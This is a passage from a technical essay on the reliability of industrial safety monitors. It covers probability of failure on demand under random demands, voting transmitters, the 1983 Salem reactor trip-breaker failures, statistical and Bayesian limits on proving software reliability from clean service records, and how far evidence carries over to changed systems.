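If a pressure transmitter has a failure rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and faces four random demands a year, the mean interval between demands is 2,190 hours and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.011. With a planned test every three months instead, the PFD would be about 0.0055. Four random demands a year therefore give about the same PFD as two evenly spaced planned tests.

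The reason is that random demands cluster. Two may come in the same week and the next one seven months later. A dangerous event can happen at any time, so it is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and by the end of a long gap a fault has had plenty of time to develop. If the gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then as long as λ is small

PFD ≈ λ(μ² + σ²)/(2μ)

When tests are evenly spaced, the interval between them doesn't vary, so σ = 0 and the figure is λμ/2. It rises to λμ for a Poisson process, where σ = μ. Some routine demands, such as hanging the drill pipe, are nearly regular, so their figure is closer to λμ/2.

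Jin and colleagues also consider averaging the risk within each gap and then across all gaps, which gives only λ/(2d). This figure is too low because it gives a gap of two days the same weight as one of seven months. For Poisson demands, the correct average is the larger figure, λ/(λ + d). Jin and colleagues recommend it as the more conservative figure, to allow for the uncertainty of random timing, but it contains no such allowance.

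### When the demands stop coming

A plant that relies on real demands as tests can't control when they come. If demands average four a year, about one in seven gaps between them lasts more than six months. If drilling slows down, the gaps grow and the protection weakens, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

Jin and colleagues conclude that planned tests add nothing, unless they are very frequent, when demands already reveal every failure. That goes too far. A single planned test on a fixed date each year would lower the transmitter's PFD from 0.011 to about 0.008, because it breaks up some of the long gaps. Later in the paper, they propose a more efficient arrangement. The plant sets a maximum time since the last demand or test, and runs a planned test only when that time has passed. For the example transmitter, this gives:

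| Longest gap allowed | Planned tests per year, on average | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0.011 |
| One year | 0.07 | 0.010 |
| Six months | 0.6 | 0.0075 |
| Three months | 2.3 | 0.0046 |

The six-month limit looks like the best trade-off here. It removes almost a third of the risk and requires about two planned tests every three years. Jin and colleagues mention a three-month limit, equal to the mean interval, as one option. It would bring the PFD below that of quarterly planned tests, but the plant would still have to carry out more than half as many planned tests as before.

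A plant can use these figures only if it counts its demands. Jin and colleagues suggest comparing the actual demand rate with the assumed one, perhaps once a year, and adding planned tests if the PFD is worse than predicted. The standards already mention the need to monitor demand rates, but the researchers had seen little evidence that companies did so.

### Two votes out of three

Their worked example has three pressure transmitters, and two must agree before the system acts. The transmitters raise an alarm during routine drilling and would also trigger a shutdown. The pressure passes the set value about four times a year without danger. Instead of scheduling tests, the plant has somebody check all three transmitters each time this happens.

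The system fails when at least two transmitters have failed. After a time t, the chance of that is 1 − 3e^(−2λt) + 2e^(−3λt). Averaging over the random time since the last demand gives

PFD = 1 − 3d/(d + 2λ) + 2d/(d + 3λ) ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 16 times better than the single transmitter, but random inspection timing raises the PFD of three transmitters by a larger factor than it does for one. If inspections came exactly every three months, the three transmitters' PFD would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly six times lower. The chance of two failures grows roughly with the square of the time since the last inspection, so a few long gaps account for most of the average.

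The calculation also assumes that all transmitters have the same constant failure rate, that inspections take no time, and that when staff find a fault, they make the plant safe and repair it immediately. Probably the most generous assumption is that failures are independent. If one failure in twenty disabled all three transmitters together, the PFD would rise by about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, to roughly 1.2 × 10⁻³. Jin and colleagues leave these common cause failures out of the example, though they mention that engineers can add them with a standard method.

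Checking all three transmitters matters even more. When two votes are enough, a correct response shows only that at least two transmitters worked, and the third may have been broken for years. Jin and colleagues likewise point out that after a successful gas alarm, nobody knows without further effort whether two or three detectors detected the gas.

They do not calculate what happens if the plant skips the check, but the same assumptions give an answer. With three working transmitters, the first failure comes after an average of 1/(3λ), or about 66,700 hours, and nobody notices because the other two still agree. The second comes after another 1/(2λ), or 100,000 hours on average. The system is then out of action until the next demand, on average 2,190 hours later. If the plant then repairs everything, the system is out of action for 2,190 of about every 168,857 hours, a PFD of about 0.013.

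Without inspections, the figure is 19 times as high as with them. It is also slightly worse than the 0.011 for a single transmitter, because the voting system fails once two of its three transmitters have failed, and without repairs this happens sooner on average than the failure of one particular transmitter. The danger builds up slowly, so a plant could easily see years of successful responses first. After five years of successful responses without an individual check, there is about a 42% chance that one of the three transmitters has already failed.

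Inspecting every component after every demand takes time and effort, and Jin and colleagues think that the safety system may have to do it automatically. For the transmitters, the system can do this simply by storing each one's signal as well as the result of the vote, so that a dead transmitter shows up at the next demand.

### A valve that holds but may not seal

The calculations so far assume that a routine demand can reveal every kind of fault, which isn't true for the pipe ram. Hanging a drill pipe shows that the ram closes and carries the weight, but inspecting the hanging pipe doesn't test whether the seal holds pressure. A ram with a damaged seal can close and carry the weight, yet still leak when it has to stop the flow from the well.

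Jin and colleagues handle this with the coverage θ, as in the formula for partial tests in the previous section. With a full planned test at interval T, their formula is equivalent to

PFD ≈ θλ/(d + θλ) + (1 − θ)λT/2

The first part lacks the factor of one half because the demands come at random. The formula is valid only if planned tests are much rarer than demands.

Suppose a ram has the example failure rate and is used routinely four times a year, routine use reveals 70% of its faults, and the crew runs a full test every four years. The faults that routine use reveals contribute 0.008 and the others 0.026, for a total of 0.034. Using the ram twice as often would lower the total only to 0.030. If the crew dropped the full test because of the ram's good record, the faults that routine use can't reveal would alone contribute about 0.06 on average over ten years, and the figure would keep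 rising.

Planned tests don't cover every fault either. Jin and colleagues note that full coverage would require recreating the dangerous conditions the system is meant to respond to, such as releasing flammable gas to see whether the detectors respond. A real leak might therefore exercise parts of a gas detector that a planned test misses. Neither real events nor planned tests always cover more, so engineers have to compare them fault by fault.

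Jin and colleagues want more industrial cases and more research before companies adopt their proposal. They also warn against counting false alarms as tests. A false alarm does show that a monitor can trip, but counting false alarms would make a design that has many of them look very reliable on paper. Frequent use may also wear out equipment, and their constant failure rate doesn't account for this. They mention that another standard, ISO 13849, has a method for including this extra stress.

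### The Salem failures of February 1983

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown of a reactor at Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, failed twice in four days. Nobody at the plant noticed the first failure. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

Two circuit breakers at Salem Unit 1 supply power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. They are in series, so the rods drop into the core if either breaker opens. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage trip releases a latch when it loses voltage, and the shunt trip works when it receives current. The automatic protection system acted only on the undervoltage trips, but an operator's manual trip acted on both devices.

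On 22 February, during startup at 20% power, the plant lost one of its electrical supplies and the water level in the steam generators fell. The automatic system sent its signal, but both undervoltage trips stuck and the breakers stayed closed. About three seconds later an operator tripped the reactor by hand, the shunt trips opened the breakers, and the rods dropped. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the events, reports that the plant's investigation concentrated on the reasons for the manual trip and missed the breaker failure.

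After the plant restarted, the water level fell again on 25 February, at 12% power, and both breakers failed to respond to the automatic signal. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, long enough for the failure to be noticeable. Even so, *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that they needed about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed.

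Neither event damaged the plant. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in each event at about 0.0023, given that the automatic trip had failed. This may be too high because the NRC's model did not account for the low power, which would have made the reactor easier to protect.

### How a good operator hid a broken monitor

The first failure, on 22 February, was hard to see because the operator shut the reactor down at nearly the moment when the automatic system should have. From the control room, the result looked much as it would have if the automatic system had worked. NRC staff judged the operator's response prompt and fully satisfactory. When the NRC issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) on 25 February, it still wrote that nobody could determine whether the shutdown had been manual or automatic.

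Salem's computer had printed the sequence of events. When NRC inspectors arrived on 26 February and asked questions, the plant went through the printout again and found that both breakers had failed. A control room panel had also shown which alarm came first, but the operators cleared it without noting the cause of the trip, so that evidence was lost. According to Dircks, the plant reviewed each trip but had no formal procedure for doing so.

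A masked demand gives no information about the automatic system, so it shouldn't count towards d. If operators act first in half of all cases, the example transmitter has two informative demands a year instead of four, and its PFD doubles to about 0.02. Real events therefore provide less evidence about a plant's monitors when its operators are more alert. This is a reason to record which signal arrived first and what it did, though not to make operators wait.

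Salem also had a real success on record, but it turned out to be very weak evidence that the breakers were reliable. On 20 February, two days before the first failure, both breakers had worked properly when the reactor tripped. With the example failure rate, the chance that a device breaks within two days of a success is about 0.00024, and for two independent devices it is roughly one in 17 million. The usual model did not describe these breakers. Both had been poorly maintained in the same way, so their failures were not independent. Their latches were worn and lacked lubrication, and such a latch can release one day and stick the next. A single success is much weaker evidence against an intermittent fault than against a permanent one.

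There had been other warnings. At Salem Unit 2, one breaker had failed to open in a test in August 1982 and in a real trip in January 1983. In the January trip, the other breaker opened and the reactor shut down. Similar single failures had occurred at four other plants, again without preventing a shutdown. Anyone who checked only whether the reactor had tripped would have counted the real trips as successes. After the January failure, staff cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the undervoltage trips of Unit 1 with a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, present. The work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations, and the breakers had received no preventive maintenance since installation.

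### What the plant's tests had missed

Before the failures, Salem tested its breakers every week with the shunt trip, but it tested each breaker's undervoltage trip only once every two months. The weekly tests showed that a breaker could open, but they could not detect faults in the undervoltage trip. They may even have made the failures more likely. NRC staff listed operating the breakers more often than the design intended among the likely contributors, and later rejected a proposal to continue the weekly tests, citing the additional wear.

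After the second failure, the plant's staff lubricated the failed devices and operated them by hand. After that, nobody could reproduce the fault. When Westinghouse examined one of the devices, it could not rule out excessive friction, because this handling would have removed the signs. An inspection after a demand is much more useful if it begins before anyone tries to fix the equipment.

Before the reactor could restart, the plant replaced the undervoltage trips. The manufacturer had operated each new one 25 times, and the plant operated each another ten times in its breaker, all without a failure. Salem first proposed one combined test before each startup. After discussions with the NRC, it agreed to three separate tests, as Dircks reports:

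- the undervoltage trip of each main breaker, on its own
- the shunt trip of each main breaker, on its own
- the switches for the manual trip.

The plant has to run these tests before every startup unless it has completed them within the previous 24 hours. It also agreed to test both devices every month and to measure, every six months, the force the undervoltage trip exerts and the force the breaker needs. These measurements can reveal that a latch is getting stiff before it sticks, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

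NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-04* (1983) warned plants that General Electric breakers had recently failed to open at other plants when the undervoltage trip was tested separately. The NRC had also asked other plants with the Westinghouse type used at Salem to test their breakers, and those tests found no failures. This supports the view that Salem's maintenance was to blame, although one plant had yet to do the test.

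### Reviewing every trip

Salem also introduced a formal review after every reactor trip. Two supervisors with operating licences must establish whether the trip was manual or automatic, check the computer printout and recorder charts, and list any unusual alarms. They also look for expected alarms that never came, which people tend to overlook. The operations manager may authorise a restart only if the review clearly shows the cause and all equipment worked as designed. Otherwise, a committee must examine the case and a more senior manager decides.

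Such a review on 22 February would very probably have revealed the failed breakers before the plant restarted. The NRC soon extended the idea to the whole industry. Its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told operators to make sure, before restarting, that they fully understood the causes of an unplanned shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded.

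Plants also needed the equipment to do this. NRC's *Issue 75*, which summarizes the measures that followed Salem, includes a requirement that plants be able to record, recall and display enough data to diagnose an unplanned shutdown. Contractors who assessed Unit 1 of Pennsylvania's Beaver Valley plant for the NRC considered which quantities the recorders captured and how well the sequence-of-events recorders performed. Without this equipment, a real event could hardly meet the requirements of a test.

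The most direct repair was to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trips as well, so a stuck undervoltage trip no longer prevents an automatic shutdown at plants with this type of breaker. But the change also made real events less informative. The breaker now opens if either device works, so a successful automatic trip can hide a failed undervoltage trip, as the manual trip did in 1983. The NRC therefore also required plants to test the two devices independently.

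## How much can a clean service record prove?

The calculations so far started from a known failure rate. Often nobody knows the rate, and the plant has only a record showing that the monitor responded correctly to all n demands. In the simplest case, the record covers one unchanged system under unchanged operating conditions and lists every response accurately.

Let p be the chance that the monitor fails on any one demand, and assume that p never changes. This assumption suits software better than a relay contact, which can break between one demand and the next. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it fails when an outside input happens to trigger one of them.

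### The zero-failure bound

If the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad monitor is unlikely to produce a long clean record, so engineers look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence rises quickly as the target PFD gets smaller:

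| PFD to be shown | Failure-free demands | Years at four demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 749 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7,489 |

One failure in the record would raise the 2,995 to about 4,740.

No plant can wait 750 years, but there are faster ways to collect demands. A hundred identical monitors in the same kind of service would need seven and a half years, and a test rig that simulates demands might need only days. Both methods mainly give evidence about the units' shared design, not the condition of any one unit.

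Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that the 95% describes the test: a monitor with a PFD worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this monitor's PFD is below the bound. If one of 100 designs is practically perfect, the other 99 have a PFD of 0.0015, and all of them face 2,995 demands, the perfect design passes and each of the others has a 1.1% chance of passing. On average, about 1.1 bad designs also pass, so a design that has passed is slightly more likely to be bad than good. Estimating how likely a monitor is to be good after it passes also requires an estimate of how likely it was to be good before the test.

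### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are far stricter than a PFD of 0.001. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known one, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

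Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a direct demonstration would take. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, the first failure would come after 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or after 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer gives the system a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand clean hours, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion clean hours. A favourable prior opinion helps only if it is very strong. In one of their examples, the system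 needs a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer essentially has to believe it does before the test begins.

Both papers discuss ways around the problem. One is to track how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The easy bugs show up early, and those that remain can be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

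Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anything up to about 0.01 for that hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder, so they tend to make several versions fail at once. Measuring the rate of coinciding errors directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

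Safety monitors can be tested faster than flight controls because demands on them are rare. A test rig can run through in seconds the demands that a plant would take years to produce. In Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time for the same 10⁻⁹ requirement falls to 1.3 years. They consider this optimistic because someone must also check whether each answer was correct.

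In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a response was right. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle overlooks the failures that matter, another million clean tests won't remove that chance.

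They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can gather. British nuclear guidance did set such a limit, under which no PFD better than 10⁻⁴ was assumed for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, according to Salako and Zhao, the target was 10⁻³ for the software-based protection system and 10⁻⁴ for a hardwired backup. Simulated testing is feasible for either target. The product of the two targets is 10⁻⁷, the figure Littlewood and Strigini quote for the plant's whole protection system, but multiplying them is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Hardwired circuits and software probably share fewer faults than two programs do, but no feasible test could confirm independence at that level.

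### What "proven in use" requires

Standards let manufacturers use service records as evidence, under conditions meant to ensure that the demands in the record are worth counting.

IEC 61508 covers most industries outside avionics and medical equipment (Ladkin, 2011, *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*). It allows a manufacturer to call a component "proven in use" if its function is clearly limited and documents show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The service record must come from one specific configuration, and it may count only periods in which users effectively detected and reported all failures. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ, the manufacturer has to add analysis and testing.

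The same standard also recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the strictest of its four safety levels, where the PFD must be below 10⁻⁴ and the test is hardest to complete. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, sets a minimum length for the record. For the strictest of its four levels, the rate of observable incidents must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 70% confidence. An observable incident is a failure reported to the manufacturer that the component caused and that could have led to a dangerous situation. The zero-failure calculation gives −ln(0.3)/10⁻⁹, or 1.2 billion hours. Most industries can't accumulate that many hours, but carmakers can, because a million cars driven an hour a day reach the total in a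 little over three years. The 70% confidence level is lenient, since a component exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of a clean record. At 95% confidence, the requirement would be 3 billion hours.

Counting hours can also hide how rarely a monitor had to act. Suppose a car's monitor faces one demand every 10 million hours. The 1.2 billion hours then contain about 120 demands. This is only enough to show, with the same 70% confidence, that the PFD is below 0.01. The incident rate is low mostly because the dangerous situation is rare, and it would rise if that situation became more common.

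In aviation, the guideline DO-178C lets an applicant propose service history as evidence for existing software, and the certification authority decides how much credit to give. The applicant must show that the software was under version control throughout the period, identify every change, and analyse its effect. Uncontrolled changes can make the record useless as evidence. The applicant must also be able to retrieve all in-service problems from a reporting system and explain how it calculated the hours and error rates.

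These requirements correspond to parts of the formula. Without version control, nobody knows how many demands, n, the current program has faced, and a monitor that is updated monthly may never face more than one or two per version. How much of an older version's record still counts is a separate problem. Without reliable reporting, a clean record may hide failures that nobody reported. If users report only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

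Aviation sets no numerical target for software errors because, according to its guidelines, the available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reason but object that certification then relies on good practice, which gives far less assurance than is needed. In 2011, they complained that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system.

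### Stating only one prior belief

The example of the 100 designs showed why assessors need a prior to interpret the record. A prior is a distribution of belief over the possible values of p before the test. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to spare them from inventing one.

In the method's basic form, the assessor states only that, with probability θ, the PFD p is at most ε. The developers aimed for ε, which is well below the monitor's required target p_T. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in p ≤ p_T after n successes. Salako and Zhao (2022) review the method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

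The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because in the good range that is where a clean record is least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p_T, where the monitor misses the target but still has the best chance of a clean record. Nothing lies between ε and p_T, since belief placed there would count in the monitor's favour. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p_T)ⁿ]

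For example, an assessor might start with a confidence of θ = 0.8, with ε = 10⁻⁴, p_T = 10⁻³ and n = 1,000 demands. A monitor that fails with probability ε on each demand has a 90.5% chance of a thousand successes, and one that fails with probability p_T has a 36.8% chance. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724 and the other term in the denominator is 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074, so a thousand successes raise the confidence from 0.80 to 0.724/0.798 = 0.91. To reach 0.95, the assessor needs 1,731 successes without a failure.

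### When demands come in bursts

The formula still assumes that demands are independent. But a storm may trigger a pressure monitor fifty times in an hour, and those fifty successes may provide little more evidence than one. Failures can cluster too. Salako and Zhao mention that inputs can drift into a region the software handles badly and stay there, and that a first failure can corrupt the program's memory and make further failures more likely.

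Their model adds one number, q, the chance that the monitor fails again on the demand right after a failure. If q = p, demands are independent. If q = 1, the monitor fails on either every demand in the test or none, so the chance of n successes is 1 − p for any n. A monitor with a PFD of 0.001 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length. Setting q = 1 describes a test in which every case is too easy, or one whose oracle misses failures.

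Suppose that the assessor from the example gives a probability of φ = 0.05 to positive correlation, meaning that q is larger than p. In the worst case, this 5% belongs to a monitor just above p_T with q = 1, and the confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − p_T) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p_T)ⁿ]

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if independent | Confidence with φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
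| 3,300 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 30,000 | above 0.999 | 0.44 |

With this small doubt, confidence peaks below 0.95 at about 3,300 demands and then declines. Salako and Zhao proved that confidence eventually falls to zero for any assessor who assigns some probability to positive correlation and spreads the rest smoothly over the possible values of p.

More successes can make a monitor look worse because a monitor with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ should fail about three times in 30,000 demands. If the test shows no failures, the better explanation is that it can't detect them. The decline in confidence also depends on the worst-case assumption that a good monitor is no better than ε. If the 80% belief is that the software has no faults (ε = 0), confidence levels off at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 0.94, instead of declining. Once it levels off, more of the same tests are useless,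 and the assessor should check the oracle and the choice of test cases.

In Salako and Zhao's calculations for self-driving cars, confidence can approach certainty after a few isolated failures but not after a perfect record, because the failures show that the test can detect them and that they don't always come in unbroken runs. Reaching that confidence takes much more testing after each failure.

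### Predicting the next demands

A plant's managers may want to know how likely the monitor is to handle the next m demands without a failure, rather than a bound on p. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the worst case for this question, for any number of stated ranges of p and for records that include failures.

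They found that a single prior statement is not enough once a failure has occurred. Suppose the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges, a good range that includes p = 0 and a second range covering all higher values. The worst-case chance of future success is then zero, however many successes the record contains, because the worst prior puts all of the good range's probability at p = 0, which the failure has ruled out, and the rest close to p = 1. In the earlier example, one failure in the thousand demands would reduce the confidence in p ≤ p_T from 0.91 to zero, because the assessor never said that the monitor might be good but imperfect. Stating a belief about a third range, with a lower limit above zero, solves the problem.

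Salako and Muhammad also compare their method with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To reach a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed, the ordinary calculation requires 4,602 failure-free demands. Their more conservative method uses only the prior's probabilities for three ranges of p, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and requires 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, including the failed demand and the earlier successes. Both totals assume that the repair changed nothing. That assumption is usually more cautious than restarting the count after the repair.

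The tenfold difference shows how much the shape of the prior can affect a calculation that seems neutral. The example is extreme, however, because a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives a 99.99% probability to a PFD worse than 10⁻⁴. Hardly anyone would believe that about a carefully built safety monitor.

### How much of the claim was there before the test?

Conservative Bayesian inference makes the assessor's assumptions visible and avoids adding others for mathematical convenience. In an example with θ = 0.75, Salako and Zhao compared it with a standard curve that engineers often use as a prior. Both were consistent with the assessor's one statement, but the curve gave more confidence because of its shape, which nobody had justified.

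The method does not protect against an optimistic θ. This table repeats the running example, with independent demands, for other starting beliefs:

| θ | Confidence after 40 demands | Confidence after 1,000 demands | Demands needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 4,810 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 830 |

An assessor who starts at 0.9 needs about a sixth as many demands as one who starts at 0.2. Salako and Muhammad concede that, for very high reliability, the stated beliefs strongly influence the result. An assessor might base them on analysis of the code, the developers' methods or successful use elsewhere, but turning this evidence into a number like 0.8 is largely a matter of judgement. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much good development practices improve the chances of success.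 They noted, for example, that nobody collects figures on how often properties that engineers have "proved" about a program turn out to be false.

For a monitor with four demands a year, the 40 demands in the table represent ten clean years. That record raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 80.6%. To claim 95% confidence at the end, the assessor would have had to start at about 94.8%.

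## Does evidence carry over to a changed or similar system?

The calculations in the previous section assume one unchanged system under unchanged operating conditions. Few real records meet that assumption. Manufacturers fix bugs and release new versions, operators move equipment to new places, and a plant that buys a monitor usually relies on the record of other units of the same model.

Each of these changes weakens the record for a different reason. A new version may contain new faults. New operating conditions do not change the faults but may trigger them more often. Another unit of the same design has the same design faults as the original but a different history of wear, damage and repairs.

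### Another unit of the same design

As the relay-contact example showed, the NRC doesn't let a plant excuse a missed test because similar equipment works. Yet the nuclear industry relies on tests of similar units to show that equipment will survive an accident, which sounds harder to establish. In equipment qualification, a laboratory artificially ages a sample transmitter, then exposes it to the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. This usually ruins the sample, so the plant installs other units of the same model. American rules also accept a test on an item that is only similar if an analysis supports the comparison.

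The two practices are compatible. A seal's ability to survive hot steam depends mostly on its material and design, which all the units share, while whether a contact has burnt since last spring depends on that contact's own history. Qualification evidence therefore carries over only as long as the shared properties stay the same, so the old test no longer applies if the manufacturer switches to a cheaper seal.

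Engineers also estimate a unit's failure rate from the records of similar units. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe the two-stage Bayesian models that the nuclear industry uses for this. Such a model treats each unit's failure rate as a random draw from one common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the units' records. The estimate for a new unit starts at the average rate and gradually changes as the unit builds up its own record.

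The more similar the units are, the less one unit's record changes its estimated failure rate. Suppose the average failure rate across units is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one unit has run for five years without a failure. If the units' rates follow a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 times the mean, the estimate for this unit falls by 10%. If the standard deviation is 2.2 times the mean, the estimate falls by about half.

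Littlewood and colleagues object to these models for two reasons. First, the assessor needs a prior for the common distribution itself, which is even harder to justify than a prior for one system. Second, the units must be similar enough for the records to be relevant, which is difficult to show for software-based systems from different industries.

### "At least as safe as before"

Some regulators accept a comparison with an existing system as an argument for safety. French railway law requires that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before. The US Food and Drug Administration's simplified 510(k) procedure lets a manufacturer sell a medical device if it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

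The industrial standard IEC 61508 is stricter. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), it accepts a service record only for an identical system under identical conditions. The standard does leave some room for different conditions, as the previous section explained. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider the requirement too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant after such a change, though slightly less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

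A comparison with an older system also depends on how good that system was, since a device that is no worse than a mediocre one may be mediocre too. Doubts add up when each new product is compared only with the one before it. If an assessor is 90% confident that each of five successive replacements is no worse than its predecessor, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five comparisons hold is about 59%.

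### What makes "no worse" believable?

Salako and colleagues describe six situations that could support such a belief. In one of the strongest, engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its PFD cannot be higher, whatever the old PFD was. They still leave some doubt, because in rare cases an added safety device makes things worse.

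A bug fix is limited evidence that a system has improved, because it removes known failures but sometimes introduces new ones. Confidence in the improvement should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse. Replacing the whole system with one built using better methods is even weaker evidence. Better methods produce better systems on average, but this replacement may be worse than its methods usually produce, or the old system may have been better than its methods usually produced.

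For new operating conditions, the argument can be written as a sum. Let tᵢ be the share of demands of type i, and qᵢ the chance that the system fails on a demand of that type. Then

PFD = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + t₃q₃ + …

If the difficult types of demand become rarer and every qᵢ stays the same, the PFD falls. A laboratory can therefore test with an exaggerated share of difficult demands, so that real service should be easier than the test. This works only if the list of difficult types is correct and the demands within each type stay the same. For example, "rain" can mean drizzle in one city and a flood in another.

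Sometimes engineers know only from experience with earlier products that software tends to fail more on certain types of demand. Salako and colleagues point out that this supports only a claim about average PFDs, which is weaker than a claim about the particular system.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a replacement component can meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the component must do in the system.

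### How much is the belief worth?

Littlewood and colleagues turned the informal idea into a probability. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system's PFD is no higher than the old one's. Suppose, generously, that the assessor knows the old PFD exactly and calls it p_A. In the worst case, the new system's expected PFD is then

1 − c(1 − p_A)

With p_A = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.101, a hundred times worse than the old system. It is so high because the assessor leaves a 10% chance that the new system is worse but sets no limit on how much worse, so the worst case is a system that fails on every demand.

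Tests of the new system quickly rule out such extreme cases. In the next table, the assessor is assumed to be 99% confident that the old PFD is at most 0.001, and c is again 0.9. In the last column, the assessor also believes with 50% probability that the old system has no faults.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Worst-case expected PFD | With a 50% chance that the old system is faultless |
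|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

Ten successful demands already reduce the figure by a factor of about 20. But in the middle column it never falls below 0.001, no matter how many demands succeed. The assessor's statements are compatible with a prior that gives no probability to any lower PFD, and testing cannot shift belief to a value the prior excludes. The last column has no such floor, because if the old system may be faultless and the new one is probably no worse, the new one may be faultless too.

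Comparison therefore helps most when the assessor already has a very high opinion of the old system. It can even be less useful than ignoring the old system. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, with c = 0.9, it takes 100,000 failure-free demands to support an expected PFD of 0.000114. A standard test that ignores the old system needs about 40,400 to support the same figure at 99% confidence. The two results are only loosely comparable, because one is an average and the other an upper bound, but the difference is large enough to show how much more testing a 10% doubt can require.

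### Why the old record makes an optimistic prior

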